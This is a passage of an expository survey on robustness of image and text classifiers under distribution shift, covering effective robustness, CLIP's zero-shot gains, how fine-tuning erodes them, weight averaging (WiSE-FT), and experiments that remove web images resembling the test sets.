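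Their example doesn't specify β, but the ImageNet formula of Recht and colleagues can serve if it is extended to 90% accuracy, which is higher than that of any model they tested. The formula predicts 68.6% for model A and 79.7% for model B, so ρ = 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points for A and ρ = 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points for B. Model A therefore handles the shift better than its standard accuracy predicts, and model B handles it worse. B is still the better choice for someone who only needs the highest OOD accuracy.

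A model can also gain effective robustness by getting worse. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing in random answers lifts a model above the line. If the VGG network in the table above guessed one of the ten classes at random on half the images, its accuracy would fall from 93.0% to 51.5% on the old test and from 84.9% to about 47.5% on the new one. A model on the probit line with an old-test accuracy of 51.5% would get roughly 34% on the new test, so the random guessing produces an effective robustness of about +13 points.

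For this reason Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f). It is the change in accuracy on the shifted data when a robustness method turns model f into model f′. For the guessing network, τ is about −37 points. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

### Robustness methods and extra data in 204 models

Taori and colleagues computed these measures for 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Many conditions were synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with noise, blur, simulated weather or adversarial perturbations (small changes calculated to cause errors). Seven were natural shifts, which use unmodified images from other sources, such as ImageNetV2, video frames and ObjectNet (objects in a variety of scenes).

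Eighty-six of the models used a method intended to improve robustness. Many of these methods worked on synthetic shifts, but most gave little or no effective robustness on natural ones. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on repainted pictures handled distortions better, but given these low correlations, that is weak evidence about how it would do on photographs from a new source.

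Results on video frames show why the measure τ is necessary. One test scores a classifier on its worst answer within a run of nearly identical frames. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such dataset and 4.9 on another. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were less accurate on these worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50 networks, by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

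Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and its effects were small and uneven:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images from a Google collection | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same Google collection | −0.23 points |

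For EfficientNet-L2, a gain of 1.1 points reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. The number of images doesn't determine the result, since the models in the last two rows were trained on the same 300 million images, yet one had a gain and the other a slight loss. These models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

Taori and colleagues then trained models on subsets of ImageNet, using as little as 1/32 of the images in each class, or only 125 to 500 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. This agrees with what Miller and colleagues later found for same-source data. Taori and colleagues caution, however, that datasets larger than ImageNet might behave differently.

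Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a test made of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Effective robustness there reached 29.1 points among models trained with extra data. Web-scale collections contain many renditions, so this gain may have come partly from training on similar images. But robustness methods also helped on ImageNet-R, so whether they fail depends on the shift. Combining two data-augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, added 11.2 points of effective robustness, and one adversarially trained network gained 22.7 points while its actual accuracy rose by 5.7.

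Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained and tuned all their networks under equal conditions and reached a similar result. They trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets to compare ordinary training with eight methods for domain generalization, which use training data from several sources (domains) to prepare a model for an unseen one. When they picked settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains and the best of the eight methods averaged 67.2%. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group method, which had a large effect on Waterbirds, averaged 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that such methods can't work, but they found that ordinary training had been a weak baseline in earlier papers. With a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, it beat the published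 results.

### Shifts on which the line breaks down

The most serious exception in the study by Miller and colleagues is Camelyon17, a dataset of small patches from microscope slides of breast cancer patients' tissue. The model has to decide whether a patch contains tumor. The OOD test uses slides from a hospital that contributed no training data, where staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%, so a hospital that chose a model by its ID accuracy could get one that is useless on its own slides.

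Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than patches. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few. This made OOD accuracy more variable, especially when they replaced images in the test set.

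Adding independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the linear trend, with an R² of only 0.44. A simple mathematical model predicted a better fit if the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images do, and with such noise R² rose to 0.93. Fog is more complicated to describe than either kind of noise, yet its R² was 0.990, so it is hard to tell from a description of a shift whether the trend will be linear.

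The way researchers collect test data can also make the relationship between accuracy before and after a shift nonlinear. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only images that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on such a test partly reflects how the images were chosen, so reading it as a sudden gain in robustness would be a mistake.

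### When better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy

Relying on a shortcut can raise a model's ID accuracy while lowering its OOD accuracy. Suppose that judging a bird by its appearance is right 90% of the time everywhere, while judging by the background is right 95% of the time in the training source but 5% of the time elsewhere. A model that judges only by appearance scores 90% both ID and OOD. A model that uses the background for a random half of the images scores 92.5% ID and 47.5% OOD, and one that uses only the background scores 95% ID and 5% OOD. Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy would therefore select the worst of the three for use elsewhere.

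Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in real data. They took ten networks that Camelyon17's creators had trained from different random starting values and retrained only the final layer of each for one to ten passes through the training data. In nearly all the networks, more passes raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

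These differences in ID accuracy were small. To cover a wider range, the researchers also trained 24 copies of the final layer together, with a penalty that pushed the copies to rely on different features. The wider range made it clear that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Earlier studies could easily miss this decline because of how they chose their models. Teney and colleagues showed this by replotting their own ordinary models, keeping only those trained for ten passes and putting all ten networks on one graph. The decline vanished, leaving a vertical band of models with about the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) had reported such vertical bands in a large comparison, along with rising lines, flat lines and shapeless clouds, but no falling lines. A study that keeps only the model with the best ID score from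 each training run can also miss the decline, because it discards models with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between color and label changes from one domain to the next. When they chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, a method called invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% on the unseen domain and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they chose settings with data from the unseen domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. They had therefore trained much better models than the ones they selected by training-domain accuracy. They don't consider selection on the test domain a valid way to compare methods, because in practice nobody has that data in advance.

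Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how common inverse relations are. The Camelyon17 pattern is clearest among models they deliberately trained to differ, which nobody would normally deploy. However, they used only well-known training methods on five other datasets and found inverse relations to varying extents on four, including Waterbirds and a dataset of scientific papers that changes over time. Inverse relations may have other causes too. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites work by Sanyal and colleagues (2024) in which noisy data and irrelevant features turned the usual positive correlation negative.

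These relations don't set a fixed limit on what is achievable. The best published systems for Camelyon17 use additional knowledge about the task and exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in the experiments of Teney and colleagues. But Teney and colleagues doubt that scale alone would solve the problem, because more data from a biased source has the same bias.

### Correlation and the choice of shifts

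These comparisons are all correlational. ID accuracy linearly predicts OOD accuracy within a given collection of models, but raising ID accuracy by some new means might not raise OOD accuracy. The models may also be less varied than they look. Recht and colleagues noticed that convolutional networks made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, and Teney and colleagues argue that different architectures often behave alike.

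The results also depend on which shifts researchers tested. Taori and colleagues chose theirs because other researchers already used them widely, and they note that other shifts would remain even if all of these were solved. They did not test shifts in the representation of demographic groups. Teney and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra that linear trends are common because many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. If so, the close fits in the table above provide little evidence about severe shifts.

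Good results on one shift may not carry over to another. This is hard to check because models with higher ID accuracy tend to do better on every OOD test, so any two OOD tests will appear to agree. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) corrects for this in language models by measuring the correlation between OOD scores after removing the part that ID performance predicts. Taori and colleagues made a similar correction when comparing synthetic shifts with ImageNetV2, and found only weak correlations.

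Measuring effective robustness also requires deciding what counts as in-distribution (ID). Miller and colleagues still called the CIFAR-10 test set ID for networks pretrained on ImageNet, but acknowledged that the extra training data changes the meaning of the term. A model trained on images from all over the web has no single narrow source for the ID score, so its effective robustness depends on which dataset researchers use as the reference.

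## How much robustness large pretrained models gain, and what fine-tuning removes

Among the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues compared, extra training data added only a point or two of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, gained about six points on that test and far more on several others. CLIP was tested zero-shot, without training on ImageNet's labeled images, and much of its advantage depended on not having that training.

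### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each with a piece of accompanying text. The model consists of an image encoder g and a text encoder h, two networks that each output a vector. One training step takes a batch of B image-text pairs (x₁, s₁), …, (x_B, s_B) and proceeds as follows:

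1. The encoders turn every image and every text into a vector of length 1.
2. For every image i and text j, the program computes the similarity c_ij = g(x_i) · h(s_j), which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This gives B² similarities, of which only B belong to true pairs.
3. For each image, a loss function measures how far the true text stands out from the others: −log [ exp(c_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(c_ij/τ) ], where τ is a scaling factor that training also adjusts. A second term does the same for each text across all the images.
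4. The program changes both encoders slightly to reduce this loss.

Each batch contained 32,768 image-text pairs, and the model had to predict which of those texts belonged to a given image, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*. OpenAI's intuition was that a model can only do this well if it recognizes a wide variety of things in images and connects them with their names.

To classify ImageNet images zero-shot, CLIP encodes 1,000 short class texts, such as "a photo of a lemon", as vectors, which form the columns of a matrix W. It then picks the class with the largest entry in g(x)ᵀW, where g(x) is the vector for image x. W comes from the class names alone but serves as the classifier's final layer, so fine-tuning can start from it.

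### CLIP and an ImageNet model of equal ImageNet accuracy

OpenAI compared a large version of CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled images. Both classify 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet test images correctly, so the linear trend predicts the same accuracy for both on any shifted test. The last column therefore also shows the difference in their effective robustness.

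| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | Photographs, collected again | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in various scenes | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
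| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

The largest difference is the least informative, because ResNet-101 was bound to do badly on images chosen for having fooled a close relative.

The images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch are of a new kind for ResNet-101 but probably not for CLIP, because web collections contain millions of renditions such as paintings and sketches. CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R doesn't mean that it handles paintings better than photographs, because that test uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs like those both models were trained on, CLIP lost about half as much accuracy as ResNet-101 (6.1 points compared with 11.9).

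The two models differ in architecture and training objective as well as data. In controlled experiments, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues found that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause of the gain in robustness (*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*).

CLIP did much worse on some simple tasks. It learned to read printed text from web images, yet it correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test, while people get 99.75% right. OpenAI cites this as an example of poor generalization to images that the pretraining data do not cover. CLIP also did only slightly better than random guessing when counting objects or estimating the distance to the nearest car in a photo.

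### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that benchmark scores overstate real performance because models learn patterns specific to the benchmark. To test this, they kept CLIP's image encoder unchanged and fitted a new final layer to ImageNet's labeled training images.

Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 75.9% on ImageNetV2, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Across the five shifted tests, including ImageNetV2, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points.

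The rise on ImageNetV2 looks like an exception, but it is no larger than the linear trend predicts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted the trend for ordinary ImageNet models as

logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

where logit(a) = log(a/(1 − a)). Applied to the scores above, the formula gives these values:

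| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted | ImageNetV2, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.3% | +0.1 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 64.2% | 70.1% | +5.9 |
| CLIP with a layer fitted to ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.8% | 75.9% | +0.1 |

The fitted model is the most accurate of the three on ImageNetV2, but an ordinary ImageNet model with 85.4% accuracy would be expected to do just as well there. On renditions, however, the fitted model still scored 84.2%, so it kept most of CLIP's gain.

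### How effective robustness changes during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured accuracy after every pass through the fine-tuning data to find out when the advantage disappears. Most of their models were ResNets from Google's Big Transfer (BiT) family. They fine-tuned some on CIFAR-10 and others on ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments used models pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

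In the pretrained models, effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2 and on CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. Networks trained from scratch showed no significant effective robustness at any stage. The pattern held for different learning rates and loss functions, and whether the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or only its last layer.

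Effective robustness peaked higher in larger networks and in networks pretrained on larger and more diverse datasets, although the benefit of more JFT images eventually leveled off. Andreassen and colleagues suspect this happened because they kept the number of training steps fixed. On these two tests, greater scale increased effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but did not make it last.

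After fine-tuning, the BiT model kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet but none on ImageNetV2.

Stopping fine-tuning early preserves more effective robustness but leaves the model less accurate on both the original and the shifted test, because accuracy on both was still rising while effective robustness fell. Andreassen and colleagues knew of no model that combined high effective robustness with the highest accuracy.

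They also looked at which images the models got right. Every ordinary model in their comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. A BiT model at its peak got 10% of these right (237 images), and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. They looked through the 237 images by hand and found no common feature. As fine-tuning continued, the BiT model's correct and incorrect answers came to resemble those of ordinary models.

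Forgetting what was learned in pretraining does not seem to explain by itself why fine-tuning removes effective robustness. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining task, from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness than ordinary fine-tuning did. Keeping the original output classes did not help either. Starting with easier or harder examples and changing the difficulty during training also failed to combine high effective robustness with high accuracy.

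### Averaging the original and the fine-tuned model

A simple method does better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call it WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model in the ordinary way, and keep a copy of the original. Let θ₀ be the list of all parameters in the original and θ₁ the list in the fine-tuned model.
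2. Average the two lists parameter by parameter: θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁. The mixing coefficient α lies between 0, which gives back the zero-shot model, and 1, which gives the fine-tuned one.

The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run.

If fine-tuning has changed only the last layer, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch of a lemon a score of 4 for "lemon" and 1 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model gives it 2 and 3. With α = 0.5 the averages are 3 and 2, so the combined model answers "lemon". On a photograph of another lemon, the zero-shot model might give 2 and 3 and the fine-tuned model 5 and 1. The averages are then 3.5 and 2, so the combined model is right again. Each model corrects the other's errors as long as the one that is right is more confident.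 In Wortsman and colleagues' last-layer experiments, these complementary predictions seem to be the main reason averaging works.

This equivalence does not hold when fine-tuning changes the whole network. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks typically produces a network no better than an untrained one. Averaging works here because the second network started from the first, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their parameters. Why it stays high is still an open problem.

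Wortsman and colleagues report that WiSE-FT raised accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet by 4 to 6 points over prior work while raising ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. Compared with the zero-shot model, accuracy under shift rose by 1 to 9 points. On six further shifts, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photos, about 2 on each of two rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. Accuracy on the fine-tuning source never fell by more than 0.3 points.

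The method also makes accuracy under shift less sensitive to the choice of training settings. In ordinary fine-tuning, small changes in these settings had large effects on accuracy under shift, and developers couldn't identify the best settings from accuracy on the fine-tuning source. High learning rates, for instance, could raise accuracy on the source but greatly lower it elsewhere. In many experiments, α = 0.5 came close to the best result, so it is a reasonable default for developers who have no data from the new conditions.

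### Fine-tuning on small and unusual datasets

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on ImageNet, a large and varied collection. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning on smaller, more unusual datasets. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, drawings and artificially corrupted photographs. For each variant, they fine-tuned a model on it and measured how the model's accuracy changed on the other seven.

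All the models in the comparison below used the same vision transformer architecture, ViT-B/16, and had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet. They differed in their original pretraining data. LAION-2B is a public web collection of about two billion captioned images, and ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The first column of figures shows the average of the published accuracies on the eight variants, and the other columns add the published average changes to that average.

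| Pretraining data | Before | Whole network fine-tuned | Last layer only | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with augmentation | 41.8% | 43.1% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet-21K, with augmentation | 56.6% | 51.1% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | 22.6% | 58.6% | 42.5% |
| LAION-2B | 60.4% | 22.3% | 58.4% | 38.8% |

The models with web-scale pretraining were the most accurate at the start, but ordinary fine-tuning made them by far the least accurate, below even the model pretrained only on ImageNet. WiSE-FT recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy. When only the last layer was fine-tuned, these models lost just two points and remained the most accurate. Fine-tuning the whole network on a small dataset therefore removed the benefit of the larger pretraining sets.

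Drops of 38 points are surprising, and some of the loss may come from the training recipe. Hwang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model. It may have been too high for the web-pretrained ones, since Wortsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning is sensitive to such choices. Models pretrained on 400 million LAION images showed the problem but those pretrained on 100 million did not, and nobody has fully explained why.

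In other cases fine-tuning clearly improves performance under shift, as it did for CLIP on foreign traffic signs. Zero-shot CLIP read signs so poorly that fine-tuning had little robustness to remove.

### Whether ImageNet is the right reference

Researchers had used ImageNet accuracy as CLIP's in-distribution (ID) score, although CLIP never trained on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues avoided the terms ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) for this reason. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues argue that this choice distorts comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models. A model trained on web images may be much better on web images than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score, and testing ID accuracy on ImageNet alone does not reveal the difference.

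They propose predicting OOD accuracy from several ID tests that together cover the training data of all the models being compared. With two tests, the line becomes a plane:

logit(OOD accuracy) = u₁ · logit(accuracy on ImageNet) + u₂ · logit(accuracy on web images) + v

As an invented example, let u₁ = u₂ = 0.5 and v = −0.5. An ImageNet-trained model scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on web images, so the formula predicts 51% on the shifted test. A web-trained model scores 75% on both, so the formula predicts 65%. If the second model does score 65%, it has no effective robustness by the new measure. A line fitted only to models like the first would have predicted 51%, so the second model would have appeared to have 14 points of effective robustness.

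Shi and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP-like models showed less effective robustness under this kind of evaluation. They conclude that earlier work may have found surprising gains because it used ImageNet as the only in-distribution test.

The results of Andreassen and colleagues fit this account. They took a BiT model pretrained on JFT and tested it on ImageNet without fine-tuning, by matching JFT's categories to ImageNet's. It had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, although it had learned from labels and used no language. Neither model had been trained on ImageNet. The effective robustness on ImageNetV2 disappeared after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

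Even if the objection is right, CLIP still classifies 60% of the sketches correctly and ResNet-101 only 25%, which is what matters to someone who needs to classify sketches. But if good performance on the training source already predicts CLIP's scores on shifted tests, those scores are weak evidence of an extra ability to handle unfamiliar images. Testing that ability requires images unlike those on the web.

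### Distortions designed to be absent from the web

For years the standard test of robustness to distortion was ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, simulated weather and compression errors to photographs. Web images have all of these flaws, so models trained on them have probably seen such distortions already. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies six new distortions, designed to be more artificial, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. The model has to choose among 16 broad classes, such as "bird" or "boat", so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

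The LAION-C paper gives evidence that its images are further from web data than ImageNet-C's. A search of LAION easily turned up pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, computed from CLIP features, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. This shows that LAION-C is less familiar, though it can't prove that a model's training data contained nothing similar. The photographs underneath the distortions are also of a familiar kind.

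Nineteen students took the same test in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The table averages accuracy over the five strengths and shows the best published model score for each distortion.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar color | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
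| Glitched | Shifts parts sideways and separates the color channels | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with pieces of other pictures | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

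Across all six distortions, the best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, and the average person scored 47.0%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone scored 19.9%, so the newer models are far more robust even to distortions they had probably never encountered. The human figures come from only about six people per distortion, because each participant judged 300 images for each of two distortions.

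Models outperformed people most clearly when something covered the object or changed its brightness. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, leaving little useful information about it. Li and colleagues think that some models then rely on the visible background. This shortcut works because the photographs still come from ImageNet, where backgrounds correlate with classes. It might fail on a bird in an unusual place.

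The models' mistakes support the view that they see these images differently. Error consistency compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers each get 60% of the images right independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them. κ measures agreement beyond this chance level, so if they agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. Between models and people, κ reached at most about 0.45, where 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same images. High accuracy on LAION-C therefore doesn't mean a model will succeed wherever a person would.

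A model pretrained on web-scale data can still do clearly worse than one pretrained on narrower data when the distortions are unfamiliar to both. Two mid-sized vision transformers had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (85.4% and 85.5%), but on LAION-C the one pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, while the one pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K scored 47.1%. The models also differ in image resolution and in how finely they divide the image, so the pretraining data may not be the reason for the gap.

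Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large LAION-pretrained model on photographs with these distortions. Its accuracy on images with vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and on images with stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%, while its accuracy on undistorted images hardly changed. The distorted images therefore still contain plenty of information that the model could not use until its training data included the distortions.

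### Text classifiers

Before CLIP appeared, language researchers had already reported that pretraining improves robustness. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark from seven text datasets. In one test, models learned to classify short excerpts from professional film reviews as positive or negative, then had to classify full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. Pretrained transformers such as BERT lost much less accuracy than older models, including networks that read text word by word and models that only count words. More diverse pretraining data could improve robustness further, but larger models were not always more robust.

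These models were fine-tuned, so the result shows that fine-tuning doesn't always remove everything pretraining provides. But the comparison is mainly with much weaker models, which tend to lose more points under a distribution shift anyway.

*Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar, Liang and Jia, 2023) examines whether text models that need less task data to reach a given in-distribution accuracy also do better out of distribution, as earlier results on images and question answering had suggested. If so, developers could improve robustness by pursuing sample efficiency, which is easier to measure.

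Liu and colleagues used 14 datasets covering sentiment analysis, natural language inference and question answering. They increased the models' size, pretrained them on more data or used a different method to adapt them to the task, and for each change they compared models at the same ID accuracy. More efficient models had better average OOD accuracy for some combinations of task and change but not for others, and on some individual datasets the less efficient models were more robust. They conclude that general methods for improving efficiency are unlikely to improve robustness everywhere, and that developers may still have to make decisions task by task, even with large pretrained models.

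## Training experiments that control what the model has seen

CLIP differs from an ImageNet network in many ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference made CLIP more robust. Researchers have since trained models from scratch, changing one factor at a time or removing particular images from the training data. Others have run similar experiments with language and sequence models.

### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

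Fang and colleagues listed five features of CLIP that might explain its effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, training on captions instead of class labels, the text prompts used for classification, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption.

They relied on the earlier finding of Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues that the number of images does not change effective robustness, and ran no new experiment to test it. Those earlier experiments used no dataset larger than ImageNet, so this was the weakest step in the argument.

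To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. They used the Flickr addresses listed in an old release of ImageNet to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. For 94% of the images, this text includes the name of the class. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images with captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with class labels. On most of the shifted tests, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same linear trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. The best model trained only on original captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2. For a model with that ImageNet accuracy, the formula that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to ordinary ImageNet models gives 23.0% on ImageNetV2. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy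 but added no effective robustness.

In the next experiment, Fang and colleagues kept varied images but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photos; CLIP models trained on it show extra effective robustness. They started from a network trained on these photos without captions using SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photos whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, with that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with about the same effective robustness.

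Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred combinations of prompts. Some increased effective robustness, but only by lowering the model's accuracy, as mixing in random answers does. Networks trained on ImageNet alone with any of several contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

That left the kind of images as the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes. Varied images could help by teaching a network features that work on almost any image, or simply by including sketches and paintings like those in the tests. The results of Fang and colleagues fit both explanations.

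### Removing images close to the test images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether CLIP's gains came from close matches between training and test images. It measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two images' CLIP vectors. A CLIP model trained on the web collection LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the test sketches that had a duplicate in the collection, but only 35% of those whose closest training image had a similarity of 0.38. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set.

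For their main experiment, they combined about 200 million web images with ImageNet's training images and then made the combined set no more similar to the test than ImageNet is. The procedure has two steps for every test image t:

1. Find the ImageNet training image most similar to t, and call their similarity s(t).
2. Delete every web image whose similarity to t is greater than s(t).

Suppose the test contains a sketch of a violin, and the closest ImageNet picture has a similarity of 0.6 to it. The researchers would then remove a web sketch of a violin with a similarity of 0.8 and keep a web sketch of a cello with a similarity of 0.55. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on each reduced dataset.

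| Web images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Those close to ImageNet Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Those close to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The linear trend for ImageNet-trained models predicts that a model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet will score about 14% on sketches. The CLIP model exceeded that prediction by 36 points before close matches were removed from its training data and by 31 points afterward, so about 85% of its advantage remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to this advantage but are not the main factor, and that CLIP learns more general features from large and varied data.

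They also noted a gap in this argument, since deleting sketches of dogs leaves sketches of cats and other subjects in the training data. Removing all sketches would require a classifier that reliably recognizes them, which they did not have.

### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

Mayilvahanan and colleagues built such a classifier for a follow-up study, the 2024 paper that introduced the term domain contamination. They labeled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases. They judged the images by texture, because photographs keep the fine texture of things, while drawings and paintings simplify or flatten it. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that about 98% of the images accepted for each group belonged there. From 200 million web images they obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, and they left out the rest. They cleaned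 the tests in the same way, because some rendition tests contained photographs and vice versa.

They then trained the same CLIP architecture on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

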